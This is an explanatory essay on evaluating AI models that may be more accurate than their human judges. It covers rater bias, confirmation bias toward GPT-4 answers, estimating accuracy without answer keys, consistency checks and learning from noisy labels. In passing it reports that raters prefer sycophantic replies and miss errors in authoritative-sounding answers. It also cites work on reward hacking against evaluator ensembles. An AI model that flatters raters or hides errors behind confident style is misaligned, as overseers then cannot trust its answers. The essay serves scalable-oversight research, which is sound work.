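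People also have trouble seeing faults in statements they agree with. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), readers were worse at detecting slanted language in statements that matched their politics. However, the results varied by measure, and liberal readers reported seeing more bias in statements they agreed with. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and the models that wrote them as less biased. If those findings hold, raters' opinions are a poor measure of a model's bias.

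### Style in place of checking

Raters notice a confident tone at once, but checking a factual claim takes effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things, with hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were told to consult Wikipedia or Google, marked each answer for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

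| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. The cautious answers had the fewest errors, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported the most errors in them. The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles, so the exact error rates are uncertain. At any plausible rate, though, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in authoritative answers.

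Raters seem to misjudge answers even when they are paying attention. In one test, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that had been written for a different request, and raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time. But the raters also marked them as having more factual errors, even though moving an answer to another request doesn't make its facts wrong. They seem to have let a bad overall impression affect their other judgements.

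Raters' overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and with length, up to the point where answers became repetitive. These correlations alone cannot show that style causes high scores, since better answers might also be longer and more assertive. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by deliberately varying length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

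### Checking an answer after seeing it

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people time and a search engine, which might seem an obvious remedy for misjudgement. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The paper's longer version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives an example in which participants chose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed only in the verb, *klaku* or *krixa*, and according to the AI's explanation, *krixa* means "scream".

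For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and moved the slider again. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without generative AI, and set the slider a final time. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, meant to help them test its answer.

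The participants with the list were 73% accurate and those without it were 74% accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who had simply copied GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after their research, even when the answer was wrong, although the increase was then smaller. Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. After finding nothing to dispute one false answer, a participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

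That reasoning is sound only if the research would probably have exposed an error. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, that research never seems to contradict a correct answer, and that it exposes a false one with probability *c*. If the research turns up no contradiction, the chance that the answer is right becomes

0.75 / [0.75 + 0.25(1 − *c*)].

This is about 94% if *c* is 80%, but only 77% if *c* is 10%, in which case the search gives almost no reason for extra confidence. For these participants, *c* was probably low. Experts reviewed the questions that GPT-4 had suggested for testing its 12 false answers, and thought only 39% of the questions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the truth.

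The researchers offered the last 39 participants $15 for every correct answer, on top of their basic pay of $17.50 per question, but these participants' confidence in false answers still rose with research.

Another ten people answered the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 participants in the main experiment. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two others scored lower than 98% of its participants. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved the scores of both good and bad researchers towards GPT-4's own 75%, though ten people are too few to be sure. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the bias might be weaker among experts or on questions that are easier to check.

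### Knowing that an AI wrote the answer

Those participants had reason to favour the AI, because the researchers had told them it was usually right. A label alone can have the opposite effect. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The label lowered ratings a third as much as the label "False" did, according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*. Gilardi thinks readers assumed that an AI had written the headlines with no human supervision.

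Later experiments complicate this result. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people to rate the credibility of social media posts about science and health. According to The Debrief, the AI label made accurate posts seem less credible but often made false ones seem more credible. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, an experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that messages with such labels were just as persuasive. This does not contradict Altay and Gilardi, because credibility and persuasion are different measures, but it suggests that a label may change how people rate a text more than how much the text persuades them.

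All three studies concern headlines, posts and messages, not answers that raters grade. A rater's distrust of AI gives neither answer an advantage when both come from AI models, but it could distort a comparison between an AI's answer and a human expert's if the rater knows which is which.

### Why raters err in both directions

A rater who cannot verify an answer has to rely on imperfect signs that it is correct, such as how confident it sounds. Suppose 80% of correct answers and 50% of false ones sound confident, and a rater accepts every answer that sounds confident and rejects the rest. The rater will accept half of the false answers and reject a fifth of the correct ones. A more suspicious rater, who marks down everything labelled as AI-generated, will accept fewer false answers but reject more correct ones. Reducing both errors requires evidence that better distinguishes correct answers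 from false ones.

We can see both errors in the results of Recchia and colleagues. Let *x* be the share of questions on which a participant rejected a false answer from GPT-4, and *y* the share on which they rejected a correct one. With only two options, rejecting a false answer means choosing the right one, so

participant's accuracy = 0.75 + *x* − *y*.

Since average accuracy was 73% to 74%, participants must have rejected slightly more correct answers than false ones.

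The participants had some skill at spotting false answers. GPT-4 gave three times as many correct answers as false ones, so if participants rejected about equal numbers of each, they were about three times as likely to reject any given false answer as any given correct one. But the same skill would lower accuracy with a better model. If a model is 95% accurate on two-option questions, and a judge rejects 30% of its false answers and 10% of its correct ones, switching the rejected answers would correct 1.5% of all answers and spoil 9.5%, so accuracy would fall to 87%.

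### Disagreement without error

Two raters can also disagree without either being wrong, for example when they have different standards for what is offensive. Such disagreements are hard to distinguish from mistakes.

Raters' backgrounds can affect their labels on matters of judgement more than on matters of fact. For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccines. Their politics affected how they classified a comment's subject, which the paper treats as a subjective task, but had no clear effect on the more factual label for vaccination. Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other about a comment's subject as much as the annotators did overall, so most of the disagreement had causes other than politics.

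One such cause is that raters may have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that on questions such as political neutrality or emotional support, raters may make up a preference on the spot, interpret the criteria differently, or answer without a stable opinion. The paper compares this last case to a classic finding in public opinion research that people's answers to some political questions correlate only weakly over time.

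In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose each person had a fixed preference and reported it correctly with probability *q* each time. Then *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.68, which gives *q* = 0.8. In this simple model, two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time. The crowdworkers in the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues matched the original raters' choices 59% of the time. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of raters' apparent disagreement over values may be individual inconsistency.

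When informed people hold different views, a majority vote hides their disagreement. If 60% of them prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will pick A about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 will pick it about 98% of the time. The larger panel makes the label more stable, but B is just as defensible as before. A benchmark that stores only "A" will count every model that answers B as wrong. If it stored the split instead, it could give partial credit or set the question aside. Doing either would be a mistake on a question of fact, where a 60–40 split may mean only that one of the two groups is wrong, possibly the larger one.

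### What reduces error

Real expertise has the largest measured effect here. The students in the pronoun test were about 12 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers, though some of that gap may reflect closer supervision or greater effort, since the students were also local and took part in a pilot.

Giving raters more time is less clearly useful. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent judging claims barely correlated with their accuracy (r = 0.099). De Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed read slightly more slowly than raters who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word). People slow down for hard questions, so neither result proves that extra time is wasted. To find out, researchers would have to assign different time limits at random.

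In the audit by Nahum and colleagues, discussion raised agreement between the two reviewers by 17 percentage points. That gain might reflect better arguments or one reviewer giving way, and it does not measure how much accuracy improved.

Asking raters how sure they are helps remove unstable preferences. In the repeat test of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, verdicts of "slightly better" were less consistent than verdicts of "much better", and the researchers kept only the "much better" verdicts for testing models. Confidence is a weaker guide on questions of fact. Participants in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* who had search results or AI explanations to consult reported average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgements were wrong.

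A checklist can change what raters pay attention to. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first checked an answer for a list of specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. A checklist would help most where raters notice false claims but give them too little weight, and it would not help them notice errors they miss because the answer sounds authoritative.

Developers can also make the answers easier to judge. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations to use tentative wording when the model's internal probability for its answer was low, and firm wording when it was high. People then became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The method works only if the model's internal probabilities are a good guide to its accuracy and developers do not reward the model for sounding sure.

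## How to measure a model that may be more accurate than its judges

We can estimate a model's accuracy even when some labels are wrong. If we know how often the labels are wrong, we can correct the benchmark score. Otherwise, we can measure how often several judges agree. Both methods require assumptions about how the errors are related.

### What a score means when labels err

Consider a set of yes-or-no questions. Let *m* be the model's accuracy and *h* the share of labels that are right, and assume that the model's errors are independent of the label errors. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Therefore

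agreement = *mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*).

If 90% of the labels are correct (*h* = 0.9), a perfect model scores 90%. A model that reproduces every label, including the mistakes, scores 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time. The formula does not apply to the second model, because that model's errors are not independent of the labels' errors.

Under the formula, agreement cannot exceed *h* if the labels are right more than half the time. A model that scores 95% against labels that are 90% accurate must therefore share some of their mistakes. More than half of the model's errors must fall on mislabelled questions, because otherwise its score could not exceed 90%.

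If we know *h*, we can solve for the model's accuracy:

*m* = (agreement − (1 − *h*)) / (2*h* − 1).

Human judges may also be better at recognising correct answers than at catching false ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) allows for this with two rates, the share *s* of correct answers that judges accept and the share *α* of false answers that they accept. If they accept a share *r* of all answers, the model's accuracy is (*r* − *α*)/(*s* − *α*). For example, if a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of false ones, a model is 90% accurate when the judge accepts 77% of its answers, but 80% accurate when the judge accepts 74%. Small errors in measuring a weak judge's acceptance rate therefore become large errors in the estimated accuracy, and a judge who accepts correct and false answers equally often provides no information about it.

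### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

We can do without knowing *h* if we have three judges whose errors are independent. For each pair of judges, let

*c* = 2 × agreement − 1,

so that *c* is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from coin tosses. Substituting the agreement formula gives *c* = (2*m* − 1)(2*h* − 1), which is the product of the two judges' accuracies after the same rescaling. Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. For a model M and humans 1 and 2, the solution is

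(2*m* − 1)² = *c*(M,1) × *c*(M,2) / *c*(1,2).

Suppose that two humans agree on 82% of questions and a model agrees with each of them on 87.6%. The values of *c* are 0.64 for the two humans and 0.752 for the model with either human. Then (2*m* − 1)² = 0.752²/0.64 = 0.8836, so 2*m* − 1 = 0.94 and the model's estimated accuracy is 0.97. The same method gives each human an estimated accuracy of 0.9, and neither estimate requires knowing the correct answers.

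The model in this example agrees with each human more often than the two humans agree with each other. If errors are independent, that can happen only when the model is the most accurate of the three. In the 2023 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues criticise the common practice of treating agreement between annotators as the best score a model could achieve. Here the humans agree 82% of the time, and the model scores higher because it is right more often than they are.

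In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) use these equations to combine unreliable sources of training labels, such as crowdworkers and simple keyword rules. They have to assume that the sources are better than chance on average, because the equations would fit equally well if the three judges were right 3%, 10% and 10% of the time. The estimate is also less reliable when the sample is small. If the two humans happened to agree on 84% of a small test instead of 82%, the model's estimated accuracy would fall to 95.6%.

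The idea of estimating labellers' errors without an answer key goes back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). The paper considers patient records, where observers may record different answers and the true one is unavailable. Its procedure starts with a guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then guesses the answers again, giving more weight to the reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. It can handle questions with more than two possible answers, and observers who make some kinds of mistake more often than others.

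### Certifying that a model beats its annotators

Xu and colleagues estimate the highest plausible accuracy for the average human and the lowest plausible accuracy for the model, rather than exact values. They call the model superhuman if its figure is higher. Accuracy here means agreement with an *oracle*, an imaginary source of true answers that nobody can observe.

The limit on human accuracy follows from how often annotators agree. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is no less likely to be right when a colleague is right, which is plausible because people tend to find the same questions easy. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives

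average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators).

If humans agree on 82% of questions, the limit is 90.6%, close to the true 90% in the example above. A stricter version also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. This raises the limit, but by less as the number of annotators grows.

The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its agreement with the annotators' combined label, usually a majority vote. This assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as any particular false one. The wrong labels it repeats then cannot outnumber its correct answers that are marked wrong, so its agreement with the labels cannot exceed its accuracy.

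Better reference labels make the test more sensitive. The 97% accurate model in the example matches a single human on 87.6% of questions, which is below the human limit of 90.6%, so the test is inconclusive. A majority vote of three such humans is right on 97.2% of questions, and the model matches it on 94.4%, which is above even the stricter human limit of 93.8% for three annotators.

The gap must also be too large to attribute to sampling error. The chance that an agreement rate measured on *N* questions differs from the true rate by more than *t* in a given direction is at most exp(−2*Nt*²). Xu and colleagues split the gap into two parts, one for each limit, calculate this bound for each part, and subtract both bounds from 1 to get a confidence score.

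They tested the method on 100 computer-generated images of coloured shapes, where they knew the right answers. Ten crowdworkers named the most common colour in each image and, in a separate set, the most common shape. On average they were right 83.6% of the time for colours and 54.2% for shapes. Both assumptions held. When the humans' answer for shapes was wrong, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time. That model passed the test with more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes.

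The researchers then applied the test to published results on two language datasets, SNLI and SST-2. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it is to decide whether a sentence expresses positive or negative sentiment.

| Dataset | Model | Limit on average human accuracy (strict version) | Model's agreement with combined labels | Confidence that the model is superhuman |
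|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (10,000 questions) | SemBERT | 87.9% (90.4%) | 91.9% | 99.99% |
| SST-2 (1,821 questions) | StructBERT | 93.9% (96.0%) | 97.1% | 62% |
| SST-2 | BERT-large | 93.9% (96.0%) | 94.9% | None |

On a harder version of the sentiment task with five categories, no model came close to the human limit.

These certificates depend heavily on the assumption about the model. Xu and colleagues call it mild because even random guessing satisfies it, but a model that imitates its labellers well violates it. Suppose all three annotators are right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and two of the three are wrong on the other 10%. Their average accuracy is 93.3%, but their majority vote is right on only 90%. The annotators agree in 93.3% of pairwise comparisons, so the human limit is 96.6%. A model that copies the majority vote scores 100% against it, above the limit, and passes. Its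 confidence score would exceed 99.9% with as many questions as SNLI has, even though it is less accurate than the average annotator.

The experiment with coloured shapes could hardly have exposed this problem, because its models seem to have learned from computer-generated examples rather than the crowdworkers' answers, and so couldn't have picked up the crowdworkers' mistakes. Models trained on SNLI, by contrast, learn from the same kind of human labels that are later used to grade them. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions, where possible, on a small set of questions with known answers.

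### When judges share mistakes

The three-judge method errs in opposite directions depending on which judges share mistakes. In every row of the table, both humans have a true accuracy of 90%.

| | Model's true accuracy | Agreement between humans | Model's agreement with each human | Model's estimated accuracy | Humans' estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 97% | 82% | 87.6% | 97% | 90% |
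| The humans share half their mistakes | 97% | 90% | 87.6% | 92% | 95% |
| The model shares half its mistakes with each human | 90% | 82% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

Mistakes that humans share make their agreement look like accuracy and hide the model's advantage. If the model shares mistakes with the humans, the measurement overestimates its accuracy, and in the last row a model no better than the humans appears perfect. The test by Xu and colleagues is safer when humans share mistakes, because those mistakes raise its limit on human accuracy and make a certificate harder to obtain.

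Shared mistakes are common among AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and counted any departure from the human majority as an error. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Their majority vote was right on 72% of the pairs, when independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Established ways of weighting the votes, including Dawid and Skene's, recovered at most 11% of this shortfall. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes, so their mistakes overlapped too, though less.

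All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Some of those human labels may have been wrong, but in about half of the disagreements on these pairs, the models saw a contradiction where the majority saw none, which looks more like a shared habit of the models. Adding judges hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were still worth only about two votes on this measure. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, even though their combined random noise falls to 29% of a single evaluator's.

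Developers can lead annotators to share a model's mistakes by showing them its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model, and at least three had to approve each label. For one category, GPT-4's F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed labels and false alarms) was 0.28 against unassisted labels and 0.82 against labels made with GPT-4's help. Some annotators may have recognised good suggestions, but developers cannot use a benchmark built this way to distinguish that from deference to the model.

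More elaborate statistical methods can account for correlated errors if the form of the correlation is known. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) assumes a particular pattern of correlation among repeated ratings of the same item. Under that assumption, three ratings per item are too few to determine the error rates, four can leave two possible solutions, and five or more are enough. Without any such assumption, no number of ratings is enough, because an error shared equally by every judge doesn't change how they disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that finding a shared error requires either evidence from outside the panel or further assumptions about how errors arise.

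Some of that evidence can come from experts who know only part of the answer. A heart specialist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows that verdicts of this kind are enough to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Suppose that each question has *K* options and an expert correctly rules out one wrong option, chosen at random. A correct answer is never the one ruled out, while a wrong answer is ruled out with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If the experts rule out the model's answer on a share *q* of questions, its accuracy is

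1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

With four options and *q* = 5%, the model is 85% accurate. Multiplying by *K* − 1 magnifies sampling error, so this method needs more labels than an ordinary answer key. It also fails if the experts tend to rule out obviously wrong options, because a good model would seldom choose those and the method would overestimate its accuracy.

### Claims of superhuman language understanding

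Many claims that models outperform people rest on a simpler comparison, in which developers list a human score on the same leaderboard as the models. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how the makers of popular language benchmarks obtained those human scores. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six.

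On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered a random sample of 100 questions, while systems answered the full set, which in one task was more than thirty times larger. Random sampling doesn't bias the human score, but a sample this small makes it imprecise. Pay may also have affected the results. Crowdworkers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, where pay was not reported, people got 18.2% of true-or-false judgements wrong, which seems unlikely for careful readers.

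Faulty answer keys can put people at a further disadvantage. One passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the stored answer is yes. A person who understands the passage would be marked wrong, but a system trained on similar examples may have learned patterns that lead it to the stored answer. Declerck and colleagues cite research in which models did surprisingly well on tasks like SNLI without seeing the first of the two sentences. Crowdworkers had often written contradictions by adding a negative word, and the models had learned to use such words as a cue. This is a reason to doubt the SNLI certificates in particular, since a model that relies on such cues could match labels even where they are wrong.

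Mistakes shared with the labeller can distort a leaderboard. If two humans are each 90% accurate and one labels the test that the other takes, the agreement formula gives the test-taker a score of 82% when their errors are independent. A model that is also 90% accurate but shares half of its mistakes with the labeller scores 90%, so it appears eight points better than the human test-taker.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, but they add that the opposite was also unproven because nobody had made the comparison properly. Their criticism is about the human scores, so it does not show that the systems of 2023 were weak, let alone that today's are. They recommend paying and training human participants well and publishing each person's answers. Publishing individual answers would also let other researchers use the methods described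 above, which don't work when a benchmark releases only the majority label.

### Consistency checks

A judge who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell that two answers cannot both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general method, which is to ask a model questions whose true answers must be related in a known way and check whether its answers are related in that way. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the answers break this relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not show which.

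Chess is a good test because programs play far better than the people who check them. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Leela's ratings of the original and the transformed board still differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move, but put the chances at 0% once Black had made that move. Searching deliberately for inconsistent positions found up to nine times more failures than random sampling.

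Language models of the time were much less consistent. In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For 78 of the 1,560 suspects in a test based on real criminal records, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but would have granted it if their records had been worse.

Passing these consistency checks proves little, because a model that answered every yes-or-no question wrongly would never contradict itself about an event and its opposite. Improving one kind of consistency may also not improve others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on that check, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on a check with reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on a check of conditional probabilities.

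Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out that two experts who disagree cannot both be perfect, while two who agree completely could have any level of accuracy. If two judges disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 91%, whether or not their errors are independent. Corrada-Emmanuel uses similar reasoning to build alarms that go off when the judges' verdicts show that at least one of them must fall below a chosen standard.

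Contradictions can also expose some mistakes that two models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested models on pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The fraction of pairs where this happens is a guaranteed minimum for their shared error, and it can be measured without labels. The method misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, because without labels these look the same as cases where both accept only the true one.

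The researchers tested 15 models on several datasets and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Using contradictions alone, they could prove a figure of only 2% to 11%. Choosing models from different developers did not help much. When they read verdicts from the models' internal activity with the simpler of two methods, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

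The method also becomes less useful as models become more consistent. A model trained to answer such pairs consistently would rarely accept both claims, so the guaranteed minimum would approach zero even if the model accepted as many false claims as before.

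## How a model can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on

A model trained to copy people's answers can become more accurate than those people if many of their mistakes are random. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so a model that learns only the patterns in its labels will leave out many of the mistakes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper of practical lessons on training language models, says that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. That limit would hold if the model reproduced everything in its training data, including the mistakes.

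### How random errors cancel

Take a yes-or-no question, and let *p* be the probability that the true answer is yes, given everything the model can see. Suppose a careless labeller flips each true answer with probability *r*, whatever the question. The label is "yes" if the answer is yes and the labeller leaves it alone, or if the answer is no and the labeller flips it. Therefore

P(label is yes) = (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*(1 − *p*) = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*.

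Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(label is yes) − ½ = (1 − 2*r*)(*p* − ½).

If *r* is below one half, the factor 1 − 2*r* is positive, so "yes" is the more likely label exactly when "yes" is more likely to be the correct answer. The best rule for predicting the noisy labels is therefore also the best rule for predicting the truth.

Suppose that 30% of the labels on a set of photographs are wrong at random. Of the photographs that clearly show a cat, 70% are labelled "cat", and of those that clearly do not, 30% are. A model that always gives the more likely label will be right every time, although its labeller was right only 70% of the time. A model that instead reproduced the proportions, answering "cat" for only 70% of the cats, would be no more accurate than the labeller.

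Majority voting works for the same reason. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. Voting needs several labels for each question, but a model can learn from one label per question because it pools the labels of similar questions. Ten thousand photographs of cats, each labelled once, reduce the effect of labelling errors in the same way as repeated votes on a single photograph.

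With more than two possible answers, the right label can be the most common one even when most labels are wrong. If there are *K* options and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right label remains the most common as long as fewer than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the labels are wrong. This threshold is 50% for two options and 90% for ten. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that, given enough data, certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy at any noise level below this threshold.

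### Image classifiers and eye doctors

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, tested the idea on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They changed a share of the training labels to wrong digits, then measured the network's errors on correctly labelled test images. The network got 1.01% of the test images wrong when all the training labels were correct, 2.29% when half were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. In the last case, the network was right almost 92% of the time, although only 20% of its training labels were correct. They corrupted the labels only once, before training began, so the network could not have averaged out the noise by training on the same image with different labels.

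Labels with many errors are much less useful than correct ones. Guan and colleagues used information theory to estimate that 60,000 labels, 80% of them wrong, would be as useful as about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave results similar to training on the 60,000 noisy ones.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on correctly labelled images mixed with many randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, they added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11% of the labels were then right, compared with 10% by chance, yet the best network was over 90% accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network was over 85% accurate with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each correct one, the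 true class was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

One explanation for these results is that the effects of random labels roughly cancel out during training. Training adjusts the network after each batch of examples, and every label in the batch pushes the network towards giving that label. Random labels push in different directions, while correct labels push the same way and add up. Larger batches made the networks more robust to random labels, as this explanation predicts.

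Human labellers tend to mix up particular categories, so Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. The models' accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

Guan and colleagues also studied real disagreement among doctors who graded eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. On a five-point scale, two doctors gave the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same image again later repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion disagreed with a committee of three retina specialists on 23.83% of the test images. The researchers then trained a network to predict the grade each of 30 doctors would give, with the remaining doctors pooled as a 31st, and combined the predictions, giving some doctors more weight than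 others. This reduced disagreement with the committee to 20.58%. Cleaning the labels with a method based on Dawid and Skene's reduced it only to 23.74%.

The comparison is between networks, so it shows a better use of noisy labels but doesn't show whether the network was more accurate than the doctors. The method also chose its weights by how well the combined prediction matched the opinions of other doctors, so it can discount a doctor who is unreliable in an unusual way, but not a mistake that most doctors make.

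### Chess models that outplay the players they imitate

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use that term for cases where a model outperforms the best of the people who produced its data. They trained language models on online chess games written out as text. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. They did not give the models the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

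The results depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it learned from the players. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote of the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator of equally represented players cannot outperform the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs. Near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500.

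Small improvements in the choice of moves can make a large difference to a game. Suppose a game has ten critical moments, and a player finds the right move at each one 90% of the time, with lapses at random. The player will get through all ten without a mistake in about 35% of games, whereas a model that always plays the most common move will do so every time. In practice, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

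The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were not varied enough, since those players chose more similar moves in the same positions. In their view, a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random slips, but random slips do not explain the difference between players rated 1,500 and 2,000. If they are right, players rated 1,500 share most of their remaining errors with others at that level, so a vote cannot remove them. They add that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

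### Sources who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this cancelling of errors *skill denoising* and distinguish it from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They tested all three with simulated experts that wrote short texts about a fictional world. The people and places were invented, so a model could learn about them only from those texts.

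In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, it was only about as accurate as a single expert. The experts' mistakes were spread across many wrong answers, so the right answer could be the most common one even when four in five experts were wrong.

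In *skill selection*, people write mostly about what they know. A lawyer comments on the law more often than a chemist, so most of the text about law may be right even if most people hold mistaken views. When the simulated experts kept largely to their own subjects, models trained on data from enough of them were almost perfectly accurate, though each expert knew at most 10% of the facts.

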